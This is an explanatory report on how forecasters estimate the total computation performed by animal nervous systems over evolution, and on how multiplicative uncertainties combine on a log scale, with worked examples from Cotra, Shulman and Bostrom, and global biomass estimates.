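# How uncertainty multiplies in estimates of the computation done by evolution

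## What is multiplied to estimate evolution's computation, and how is the uncertainty measured?

Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much computation, in arithmetic operations, all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved more than half a billion years ago. They multiply that length of time by the number of animals and by the rate of computation per animal. They know the last two only to within several powers of ten, so their estimates differ by many powers of ten.

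People estimate evolution's computation because of an argument about how hard it is to build an AI as capable as a human. Natural selection produced human intelligence by trial and error. A genetic algorithm is a program that works in a similar way, by varying a set of candidate solutions, keeping the better ones and repeating. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine the idea that genetic algorithms on a sufficiently fast computer could repeat what evolution did. The obvious starting point for estimating how fast that computer must be is the amount of computation evolution did.

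Eight years later, Cotra (2020) used the figure in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model, Cotra compared six hypotheses, each tied to a fact of biology. The highest estimate comes from the evolution anchor, the hypothesis that training takes about as much computation as all animal brains performed over evolution. In its 2022 summary of the report, the research organisation Epoch AI describes evolution on this view as a very big search through possible nervous systems and environments, which eventually stumbled on the human brain.

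Few people expect anyone to build a transformative model this way. Cotra gave the hypothesis a weight of 10%. She also thought it very likely that this much computation, or less, would be enough with the methods of 2020, and most people who use the anchor treat it as an upper bound of this kind. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call it a "soft upper bound". Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three, partly because Cotra projects that by then it will be affordable to run as many computations as all animals in history performed.

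The ceiling may be too high or too low. It may be too high because much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and an engineer could skip those parts. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). It may be too low because any civilisation that asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. If Earth was lucky, the computation done here understates what a search would normally need. Ahuja and Schmidt list a critique by Ege Erdil that would raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude for this reason. They also list critics who want to add the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Those proposals range from a negligible amount to 10^60 operations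 for a molecular simulation of the whole Earth.

### The three factors

The calculation itself is short:

total FLOP = seconds since the first neurons × animals alive at a time × FLOP/s per animal

FLOP here means a number of operations, and FLOP/s means operations per second. Cotra multiplies the length of time by the total computation at any moment, then splits the latter into a population and a rate.

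The time factor is the age of the first nervous systems in seconds. Biologists infer it from the dates at which branches of the tree of life separated, so it is uncertain, though much less so than the other factors. Cotra takes the point where animals split from other complex-celled life, about 6 × 10^8 years ago, and writes it as 10^16 seconds. The conversion gives 1.9 × 10^16 (own calculation). She later refers to about a billion years, which would be 3.2 × 10^16 seconds. This is about three times the figure she uses, but the difference is hardly noticeable beside the uncertainty in the other factors.

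The population factor is the average number of animals with neurons alive at any moment over that span. Cotra bases it on nematodes, a phylum of small worms, and cites estimates of 10^20 to 10^22 alive today. No counts exist for the past, so she assumes that the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has stayed similar throughout.

The rate is the hardest of the three because it is unclear what would count as the right answer. Since neurons do not add and multiply stored numbers, a figure in FLOP/s means the speed a computer would need to do the nervous system's job or to simulate it, and this depends on how much of the biology someone thinks the simulation must include. Cotra assigns a nematode 10^4 FLOP/s, supported only by a footnote saying that the worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons. The human brain has had far more attention from people making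 such estimates, but Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), reported no consensus. He found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and thought it unlikely that more than 10^21 is needed. Since the plausible range for this one species spans four orders of magnitude, a single figure for the average animal of the last 600 million years deserves little confidence.

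Shulman and Bostrom count only organisms with neurons, which excludes most of the organisms evolution has tested. They put the number of bacteria and other prokaryotes alive today at 4 to 6 × 10^30, against only 10^19 insects. They leave out organisms without neurons because an engineer using electric computers has no need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. The engineer would still have to test each candidate mind, which plausibly means simulating a brain as it develops, learns and thinks. Cotra follows the same approach but concedes that it may undercount. The forerunners of true neurons might belong in the total, and for very simple animals, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nerves.

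### An amount and a speed

A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP is the number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote, runs at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s. In a day (86,400 seconds), it performs about 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP (own calculation).

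Some figures for evolution are amounts of computation and others are speeds. Cotra's central estimate of 10^41 is an amount. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS (an older spelling of FLOP/s), which is the speed a computer would need to finish the whole simulation in one year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so comparing the two estimates without converting gives an error of more than seven orders of magnitude.

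### Why multiplication turns into addition

Numbers this large are easier to work with as exponents. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent that 10 must be raised to in order to give that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. An increase of 1 in the logarithm is one order of magnitude, or a factor of 10. A factor of 2 is 0.30 of an order of magnitude, and a factor of about 3.16 is half of one.

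Logarithms suit this problem because they turn multiplication into addition: log(a × b) = log(a) + log(b) (Motulsky, Head and Clarke, 2025, *Analyzing lognormal data*). To multiply 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals by 10^4 FLOP/s, we add 16, 21 and 4 to get an exponent of 41. Errors in the exponents add too. Suppose the true population was 10^22, or a nematode needs 10^5 FLOP/s. Either change alone raises the total exponent from 41 to 42. Cotra's rounding of the time span shifts it by about 0.3.

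The scale also gives a better way to write down uncertainty than the best guess plus or minus a margin that scientists usually use. For the nematodes, take 10^21 as the best guess and 10^20 and 10^22 as the ends of the range. A margin of 9 × 10^21 reaches the upper end but puts the lower end at minus 8 × 10^21 worms. A margin of 9 × 10^20 gives the right lower end but puts the upper end at 1.9 × 10^21, about five times too low. Moving the best guess up to 5.05 × 10^21 allows both ends to be right, but that guess is about fifty times the lower end and only about half the upper one, which is surely not what someone who gives a range of 10^20 to 10^22 means.

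"10^21, times or divided by 10" gives a range from 10^20 to 10^22. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, recommend this form for much of science, and they collected published results for which plus or minus was unsuitable. In one of them, insulin in the blood of rats had a mean of 296 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around a mean) of 172. The range within two standard deviations of the mean should include about 95% of the rats, but it runs from −48 to 640, and insulin levels can't be negative. In times-or-divided form, the same data give a range of 87 to 753. Plus or minus fails here even though the standard deviation is smaller than the mean, so it cannot work for a quantity whose low and high values differ by a factor of 100.

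Measuring ratios by subtraction makes changes by the same factor look unequal. Motulsky and colleagues use the example of a value of 10 that may double or halve. Doubling adds 10, while halving subtracts only 5. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, both are steps of 0.30 in opposite directions.

### Median, interval and log standard deviation

A range and a best guess leave open how likely the values within the range are, and whether the true value could lie outside it. Describing this requires a probability distribution, and the usual choice for a positive quantity with a wide spread is the log-normal. A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. On an ordinary scale, the log-normal curve is lopsided, with a long tail of high values.

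The median and the log standard deviation determine the whole curve. The true value is as likely to be above the median as below it. The log standard deviation is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm, so it is measured in orders of magnitude. Most people find it easier to give a 90% interval than a log standard deviation. This is a range that they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. On a bell curve, that range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing its width in orders of magnitude by 3.29 gives the log standard deviation.

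The base-10 logarithm of the nematode population ranges from 20 to 22, with a median of 21, or 10^21 animals. Dividing the width of 2 orders of magnitude by 3.29 gives a log standard deviation of about 0.61 (own calculation, as are the figures that follow from it). This corresponds to a factor of about 4, so there is roughly a 68% chance that the true number lies between 2.5 × 10^20 and 4 × 10^21.

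This assumes that 10^20 to 10^22 is a 90% interval, but Cotra attaches no probability to the range. Treating it as a 95% interval would lower the log standard deviation from 0.61 to 0.51, and treating it as an 80% interval would raise it to 0.78. The curve also implies probabilities for values outside the range. With a log standard deviation of 0.61, it gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance that there are more than 10^23 nematodes, which seems too confident for an estimate rounded to the nearest power of ten.

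The median is a better centre for this distribution than the ordinary average. In a log-normal distribution, the long upper tail pulls the average up, here to about 2.7 × 10^21, while the median stays at the midpoint of the logarithms. The median also equals the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting back.

The bell shape of the curve is an assumption that no sample of data could confirm. The average number of animals alive over the last 600 million years is a single unknown number, and the spread from 10^20 to 10^22 describes the state of someone's knowledge about it. For repeated measurements, there is a good reason to expect such a shape. Limpert and Stahel explain that many small random influences produce a normal distribution when they add up and a log-normal one when they multiply. Motulsky and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 simulated throws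 of four dice, in which the sums had a symmetrical distribution and the products had one skewed to the right.

The assumption lets us compare the uncertainties in the time span, the number of nematodes and the operations per second, despite their different units, by using their log standard deviations. If someone is 90% sure of the time span to within a factor of two either way, its log standard deviation is 0.18, less than a third of the figure for the nematodes.

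## Where does the range of 10^31 to 10^44 come from?

Shulman and Bostrom's range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s spans 13 orders of magnitude because they vary one assumption, how finely a computer would have to simulate each neuron. They use a single number for how many animals there were and another for how long evolution took, so the range doesn't include uncertainty about either.

### Counting neurons instead of animals

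Cotra counts animals, while Shulman and Bostrom count neurons and assign each one a rate of computation. The number of organisms is a poor guide to the total computation, because testing the candidates is usually the most computationally intensive step in a genetic algorithm, and simulating a honeybee's brain takes far more computation than simulating that of an insect with a few thousand neurons.

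Shulman and Bostrom start with insects because insects dominate animal life on land by weight (ants alone make up some 15–20% of it). They put the number of insects alive today at 10^19, citing a figure from 1952. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom give every insect the fruit fly's 10^5, a deliberately high estimate, and get 10^24 insect neurons. They then multiply by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (small crustaceans), for a total of 10^25.

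Humans hardly affect the result. Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, so all human brains together had fewer than 10^18 neurons. That is less than a ten-millionth of the total, although human neurons have more synapses than most.

Shulman and Bostrom give no range for the 10^25, though their own figures suggest one. If the average insect had 3,000 neurons instead of the 100,000 they assume, the insect total would be 3 × 10^22, about 33 times lower (own calculation). They also push the estimate up by applying today's count to a full billion years, which they say is longer than nervous systems have existed.

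### From neurons to the speed of a machine

The remaining input is the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second. Shulman and Bostrom cite Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for four kinds of model:

- A very simple model of a single neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents across the cell's membrane, takes 1,200,000 FLOP/s.
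- A multicompartmental model, which divides the cell into many connected pieces and tracks each one, adds three to four orders of magnitude to Hodgkin–Huxley.
- A higher-level model, which represents whole groups of neurons without simulating each cell, subtracts two to three orders of magnitude from the simple model.

The cheapest of these works out at 1 FLOP/s per neuron and the most expensive at 1.2 × 10^10.

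A computer that simulated 10^25 neurons in real time would need a billion years to get through a billion years of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom want it to finish in one year, so it has to run a billion times faster than life did:

speed in FLOP/s = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

The first two numbers never change, and their product is 10^34, so the required speed is always 10^34 times the speed needed to simulate one neuron. The table shows the result for each model (own calculation). Its last column multiplies the required speed by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year to give the total computation for the run.

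| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Amount (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level, three orders below simple | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Higher-level, two orders below simple | 10 | 10^35 | 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental, three orders above Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^43 | 4 × 10^50 |
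| Multicompartmental, four orders above Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

The highest value in the speed column matches the 10^44 that Shulman and Bostrom give, but the lowest is 10^34, a thousand times their 10^31.

### Converting the speed to an amount

The range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s depends on an arbitrary one-year deadline. With ten years to finish, the machine could be ten times slower, and the range would become 10^30 to 10^43 FLOP/s. The total computation would be the same in both cases, about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

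The two are easy to mix up. Shulman and Bostrom mention the year's runtime when they calculate the range, but on the next page they say it pertains to "the number of neural computations that have been performed in our evolutionary past". A reader who remembers only the later sentence will take 10^31 to 10^44 for an amount. Bostrom dropped that wording when he repeated the calculation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he presents the range as a requirement for computers that run for one year.

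The mistake of not converting the range of 10^31 to 10^44 makes Cotra's central estimate of 10^41 FLOP look high, only three orders of magnitude below the top. The estimate is low in the converted range, more than ten orders of magnitude below the top (own calculation).

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is also very close to the 3 × 10^41 FLOP in the first row of the table. Cotra's 10^21 nematodes at 10^4 FLOP/s each perform 10^25 FLOP/s in total, as do Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each. The remaining factor of three arises because Cotra uses 10^16 seconds rather than a full billion years, which is about 3 × 10^16 seconds. The agreement is weak confirmation, since one estimate starts from worms and the other from insects with the least computationally demanding neuron model on the list. But it does mean that the two estimates differ almost entirely in how much computation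 they attribute to a nervous system.

### The missing three orders of magnitude

Getting from 10^34 down to 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with 0.001 FLOP/s, or one operation about every 17 minutes (own calculation). Shulman and Bostrom list no model that needs so little computation. They give the inputs and the range but no intermediate results, so the calculation doesn't show where the other factor of 1,000 came from.

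The printed low end of 10^31 does not follow from the printed inputs, so any explanation of it is a guess. Taking the three orders of magnitude off 10^34, the figure before multiplication by the simple model's 1,000 FLOP/s, gives exactly 10^31. Assuming 3,000 neurons per insect and leaving out the tenfold allowance for other animals gives 3 × 10^31 with the least demanding model. Or Shulman and Bostrom may have wanted a margin at the bottom for models that need less computation than the ones they list.

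Bostrom later repeats the range of 10^31 to 10^44 in *Superintelligence*, with the same estimates for the number of insects, the number of neurons and the computation needed to simulate each neuron. Oxford's catalogue entry for Shulman and Bostrom's article lists no correction, though a correction might not appear there.

The difference slightly strengthens their argument. They wanted to know whether computers would soon be fast enough to repeat evolution by brute force. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. They concluded that even another century of Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power, would not be enough.

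The claim that a century would not be enough barely holds at the printed low end of 10^31, because fifteen orders of magnitude at 6.7 years each take 100.5 years (own calculation, as are the 97 and 117 years below). Bostrom makes the same claim in the book but starts from a faster machine, China's Tianhe-2, at 3.39 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Reaching 10^31 from there would take only about 97 years, so the claim is slightly wrong for the bottom of his range. With a low end of 10^34, it would take about 117 years, and the claim would hold for every model on the list.

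The three orders of magnitude matter more for judging how uncertain evolution's total is. The stated inputs give a range 10 orders of magnitude wide, while the printed range is 13 wide. Treating each range as a 90% interval gives a standard deviation of about 3.0 orders of magnitude for the first and 4.0 for the second (own calculation).

### A range of models

There is no good reason to treat either range as a 90% interval. Shulman and Bostrom never say how likely the true value is to fall inside the range, or which part of it they think most likely. They took the least and most computationally demanding ways of simulating a neuron and calculated the total for each. The low end is for a machine that simulates neurons in groups, and the high end is for one that tracks the voltage in every branch of every cell, so the two ends estimate the computation needed for different tasks.

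Narrowing the range from 10^34 to 10^44 requires deciding whether the simulation needs Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour matters for intelligence. If there is an answer, it would have to come from neuroscience or from testing whether models that need less computation work. A survey of insects would not help, whereas a biologist with enough time and soil samples could narrow the range for nematodes.

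Someone who has a view on that question can assign probabilities to the models, using Carlsmith's estimates for the human brain as a rough guide. Divided among 10^11 neurons, his plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is 100 to 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, and the 10^21 FLOP/s that he thought unlikely to be exceeded is 10^10 per neuron (own calculation, as is the rest of this comparison). The simple model is well within the plausible range, and Hodgkin–Huxley is just above it. The most detailed model on Shulman and Bostrom's list is about at the upper limit, and the one that needs the least computation is a hundred times below the bottom of the plausible range. The printed 10^31 requires 0.001 FLOP/s per neuron, which would put a human brain at 10^8 FLOP/s, or 100,000 times less than the lowest figure Carlsmith found plausible.

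On these numbers, a one-year run would plausibly need 10^36 to 10^40 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^43 to 3 × 10^47 FLOP in total. This range is much narrower than the original, but it depends on a human brain being a fair guide to an insect's. An insect has fewer synapses per neuron, so it could well need less.

The total would be uncertain even if the choice of model were settled, because the number of neurons and the time span are also estimates. Changing either one shifts both ends of the range by the same factor without widening it. With 3,000 neurons per insect and the same tenfold allowance for other animals, every speed in the table would fall by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Using Cotra's 600 million years instead of a billion would lower them by another 0.2 (own calculation). A range from the low values of all three inputs to the high values would span more than 10 orders of magnitude,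 but Shulman and Bostrom did not calculate one.

### What an engineer could leave out

Shulman and Bostrom did not expect anyone to need the full amount of computation. They describe the range as conservative because evolution was not a search for intelligence. A bigger brain takes more energy and often more time to mature, so selection may work against it even where intelligence is useful. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before they can benefit from learning. Natural selection can also get stuck on a design that no small change improves, where an engineer would notice and try another. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal.

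An engineer could avoid much of this computation, but the savings are very hard to estimate. Shulman and Bostrom's "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude" spans 20 orders, twice the width of the range of 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s that follows from their stated inputs. A saving of 5 orders would lower that range to 10^29–10^39, far beyond any computer of the time. A saving of 25 would lower it to 10^9–10^19, and the K computer could then have finished the Hodgkin–Huxley version in about six weeks (own calculation). They say that the case for evolving AI on computers depends crucially on these savings and might need as many as 30 orders of magnitude.

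The savings should be left out of any estimate of how much computation evolution did, because they concern how much of that work an engineer could skip. When a lethal mutation arose for the millionth time, the neural activity of the animal carrying it was still part of evolution's computation. Subtracting ten orders of magnitude for efficiency gives a forecast of the computation needed to evolve an AI rather than evolution's total.

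The range also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom think a test of intelligence could take much less computation than simulating a whole life. AI programs have already learned to prove theorems or play simple games in very abstract worlds, and an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. A sceptic could reply that general intelligence needs something close to the real world. Giving the simulated animals robot bodies would provide that, but the robots would have to live at normal speed, and repeating the important steps of evolution might take them millions of years.

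Luck could raise the estimate by more than any of these factors. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines that intelligent life evolves on only one in 10^30 of the planets where simple replicators arise. An engineer who copied Earth's evolution might then have to run about 10^30 simulations before one produced intelligent life, and both ends of the range would be 30 orders of magnitude too low.

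## How do uncertainties of several orders of magnitude combine when the factors are multiplied?

Shulman and Bostrom varied how finely a computer simulates a neuron and used a single number for everything else, but the time span, the population and the computation per animal are all uncertain. The simplest range for the total is the end-to-end range, which runs from the product of the three low values to the product of the three high values. It is too wide to be a 90% interval because one input may be higher than expected while another is lower. When the inputs are independent, such errors partly cancel.

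### The square-root rule

Since multiplying numbers means adding their exponents, the errors in the exponents add up too. If the exponents for time and population are off by a and b, together they put the exponent of the total off by a + b. The variance is the average of the squared error (and the square of the standard deviation), so the next step is to square the sum:

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

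The averages of a² and b² are the variances of the two inputs. If the inputs are independent, meaning that knowing one error doesn't help predict the other, the average of ab is zero and only the two variances remain. The same applies to a third independent input, so the log variance of the total is the sum of the three log variances.

If the inputs are log-normal, so is the total, and every 90% interval is 3.29 log standard deviations wide. The widths, in orders of magnitude, therefore combine like this:

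width of total = √(width₁² + width₂² + width₃²)

When the inputs are independent and log-normal, the widths of their intervals on a log scale combine as in Pythagoras's theorem: the square of the product's width is the sum of the squares of the inputs' widths. Two inputs with 90% intervals 3 and 4 orders of magnitude wide give a product with a 90% interval 5 orders wide. Multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together would instead give a range 7 orders wide. *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (Slob, 1994) gives formulas for products of log-normal inputs and notes that they can be evaluated on a desk calculator.

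When factors are multiplied, their logarithms add, and so do the means of those logarithms, whatever distributions the factors have. Adding the variances requires independence but not log-normality. Converting variances to widths requires log-normality, because the figure 3.29 comes from the normal distribution.

The population and the computation per animal may not be independent, because small animals are more numerous and have simpler nervous systems. If the two are linked, the 2ab term doesn't vanish.

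Multiplying many small influences together tends to produce a log-normal total, but that gives little reason to expect one here, because there are only three factors and one of them, FLOP/s per animal, is much more uncertain than the others. If its distribution has an odd shape, the total will have nearly the same shape. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, similarly warns that the standard method of calculating intervals may be invalid when the dominant input doesn't follow a bell curve.

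### A worked example

Three ranges, treated as independent 90% intervals, illustrate the rule (own calculation, as are all figures derived from them). The time span is 1.6 × 10^16 to 3.2 × 10^16 seconds, or about 500 million to a billion years. The population is 10^20 to 10^22, the figures Cotra cites for nematodes. The computation per animal is 10^2 to 10^6 FLOP/s, two orders of magnitude either side of Cotra's 10^4. That range is as wide as the one Carlsmith found plausible for the human brain.

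The range for FLOP/s per animal describes uncertainty about the average, not how much animals differ from one another. A honeybee needs far more computation than a nematode, but someone who knew the right average would have no uncertainty left in this factor. *Uncertainty and Variability Analysis in Multiplicative Risk Models* (Rai and Krewski, 1998) draws the same distinction between uncertainty and variability.

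| Quantity | Low | Median | High | Width (orders of magnitude) | Log standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2.3 × 10^16 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Animals alive at a time | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 | 2 | 0.61 |
| FLOP/s per animal | 10^2 | 10^4 | 10^6 | 4 | 1.22 |
| Total (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10^39 | 2.3 × 10^41 | 3.9 × 10^43 | 4.5 | 1.36 |

Adding the middle exponents gives the median of the total, 16.35 + 21 + 4 = 41.35, or about 2 × 10^41 FLOP. The width of the 90% interval, in orders of magnitude, is the square root of 0.3² + 2² + 4², or about 4.5. Centered on the median, the interval runs from about 10^39.1 to 10^43.6. This is only half an order of magnitude wider than the range for FLOP/s per animal alone.

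The total can be written as 2.3 × 10^41 FLOP, times or divided by about 170 for a 90% interval. The same distribution gives a factor of 23 for a 68% interval and about 470 for a 95% interval. Publications differ in which interval they use. *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* (2026), for example, uses 68% for the most uncertain masses, while biologists often use 95%.

### Why the end-to-end range is too wide

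Multiplying the three inputs' lower ends, and then their upper ends, gives a range of 1.6 × 10^38 to 3.2 × 10^44 FLOP, or 6.3 orders of magnitude. If every input stays inside its range, the product reaches the top only when all three are at their upper ends. Each input has a 5% chance of being above its upper end, so if the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

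The total can also exceed 3.2 × 10^44 in other ways, such as when the average animal needs 10^7.5 FLOP/s and the other inputs are near their medians. Across all combinations of inputs, the chance of exceeding it is about 1 in 100, and the chance of falling below the lower end is the same. The end-to-end range therefore covers about 98% of the probability. Treating it as a 90% interval would give a log standard deviation of 1.9 instead of 1.36.

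The mismatch grows with the number of inputs. With three equally uncertain inputs, the end-to-end range has a 99.6% chance of containing the true value. With ten, the chance that the true value falls outside the range is about 1 in 5 million. Two forecasters with the same overall uncertainty could publish very different end-to-end ranges just because one split the problem into more factors.

*Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, has an example with three inputs, each with a high end 100 times its low end. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range that spans a factor of a million, but the correct range spans a factor of about 2,900. According to the post, multiplying the ends makes sense only if the inputs are perfectly or very highly correlated.

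The exact shape of the distributions matters less in the worked example. If the ends of the three ranges are hard limits and every exponent within each range is equally likely, the 90% interval for the total is about 4.2 orders of magnitude wide. This is close to the 4.5 from the log-normal calculation and much narrower than 6.3. OIML recommends a flat distribution like this when the limits are the only information available.

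Because errors partly cancel, it also helps to split a hard estimate into factors. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Art of approximation* (2008) give the example of oil imports. Without splitting up the problem, the lecturer's 95% interval would have run from 10^6 to 10^12 barrels a year, but an estimate built from factors came within 10% of the true value. The notes explain this as a random walk, in which each factor's error is a step up or down and some of the steps cancel.

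Splitting an estimate into more factors helps only if the factors are easier to estimate than the whole. Splitting evolution's computation into three factors leaves one that is almost as hard to estimate as the total.

### How much each input contributes

An input's share of the variance is the variance of its logarithm divided by the variance of the product's logarithm. If the inputs are independent, their log-scale variances add up to that of the product, so the shares add up to 100%. If the inputs are also log-normal, the squared widths of their 90% intervals on a log scale can replace the variances and give the same shares, without calculating standard deviations.

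In the example, the squared widths are 0.09, 4 and 16, which sum to 20.09. Time therefore accounts for about 0.5% of the variance, population for 20% and FLOP/s per animal for 80%. The interval for FLOP/s per animal is only twice as wide as the interval for population, but its share is four times as large because the widths are squared.

The table shows what better knowledge of each input would do for the total. The median of the improved input stays the same throughout.

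| Improvement | Width of 90% interval | Width of end-to-end range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Exact time span | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Half the width for population | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Exact population | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Half the width for FLOP/s per animal | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Exact FLOP/s per animal | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Halving the width of the interval for population narrows the 90% interval for the product by about 8%, while halving the width for FLOP/s per animal narrows it by 37%. A perfect count of every animal with neurons over the last 600 million years would still leave an interval 4 orders of magnitude wide, so it would be less useful than a moderately good estimate of how much computation a worm does.

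The end-to-end range doesn't show this difference. It spans 4.3 orders of magnitude whether we know the population exactly or halve the width of the range for FLOP/s per animal, which makes the two improvements look equally valuable.

Variance shares change as knowledge improves. If new evidence narrowed the range for FLOP/s per animal from four orders of magnitude to two, that input and the population would each account for about half the variance, and further work on either would help equally. The shares also depend on the initial ranges. FLOP/s per animal accounts for 80% of the variance here because its range was set at four orders of magnitude, and it would have accounted for about half if the range had been set at two.

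A similar imbalance appears in the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the rate of star formation at 2 to 16 solar masses a year, a range of 0.9 orders of magnitude, but argue that the uncertainty in the number of habitable planets per system exceeds 12 orders. If 0.9 and 12 were the widths of 90% intervals for independent log-normal factors, the interval for the product of the two factors would span 12.03 orders (own calculation), so knowing the rate of star formation exactly would narrow it by only 0.03 orders.

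### How biologists handle errors in global counts

Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how much life there is on Earth, though they have better data. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. It reports uncertainty as a fold error. Dividing and multiplying an estimate by its fold error gives the ends of a roughly 95% interval. The fold error is 1.2 for plants, 5 for animals, 10 for bacteria and 20 for viruses.

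Bar-On and colleagues usually start with several published values of the same quantity and take their logarithms. They divide the standard deviation of the logarithms by the square root of the number of values to get the standard error of the mean. They multiply this by 1.96, the number of standard errors on each side of a 95% interval, and convert the result from a logarithm back into a factor.

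Bar-On and colleagues use three estimates of the number of prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea) in the ocean: 1.7 × 10^29, 1.3 × 10^29 and 8 × 10^28 cells. The geometric mean is 1.2 × 10^29, with a fold error of 1.54 (own calculation), close to the 1.5 they report. They then multiply the number of cells by the carbon per cell, which has a fold error of about 1.4. The product has a fold error of 1.7.

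The square-root rule gives the same figure. The logarithms of 1.5 and 1.4 are squared and added, and the square root of the sum is converted back to a fold error. The table compares this figure with other fold errors that Bar-On and colleagues combine. The middle two columns were calculated for this report.

| Biomass | Fold errors of the two factors | Square-root rule | Multiplying the fold errors | Published fold error |
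|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-living ocean prokaryotes | 1.5 and 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Ocean prokaryotes attached to particles | 3 and 3 | 4.7 | 9 | 5 |
| Soil bacteria | 4 and 1.5 | 4.2 | 6 | 4 |
| Soil archaea | 4 and 4 | 7.1 | 16 | 6 |

The published figures clearly fit the square-root rule better. The result for soil archaea is a little low, but rounding could explain it, since two errors of 3.5-fold would each round to 4-fold but combine to 5.9-fold.

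Agreement between published estimates can mislead if they share a mistake. For plant biomass, seven maps agree so well that the procedure gives a fold error of only 1.1. Bar-On and colleagues raise it to 1.2, partly because the maps that use forest inventories assume that savannas and other lightly wooded land hold about half as much biomass per unit area as forests in the same country.

A much larger error affected the count of microbes beneath the seafloor. An early estimate of about 3 × 10^30 cells relied on samples from unrepresentative parts of the ocean, and a later study with broader sampling lowered it tenfold. No formula applied to the early samples would have revealed that they were unrepresentative. Bar-On and colleagues therefore usually take the largest of the uncertainties they can calculate for a quantity, and tend to round it up when data are especially limited.

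In estimates of evolution's computation, the procedure might work for the number of nematodes, but there are no data to apply it to for the FLOP/s of an average animal. The range in the worked example corresponds to a fold error of about 240 at the 95% level, compared with 20 for viruses, the most uncertain group in the biomass census.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The square-root rule is a shortcut. The general method is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the inputs many times and looks at the spread of the results. OIML sets it out in six steps, which for the worked example would be:

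1. Choose the number of trials, for example 100,000.
2. For each trial, draw a random exponent for each input from its bell curve. The curve for FLOP/s per animal, for example, has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.22.
3. Add the three exponents. A trial with 16.4, 20.6 and 5.3 gives 42.3, or 2 × 10^42 FLOP.
4. Sort the 100,000 results from lowest to highest.
5. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the exponents. (A few enormous trials would dominate the mean of the totals themselves.)
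6. Read off the 5,000th and 95,000th results as the ends of the 90% interval.

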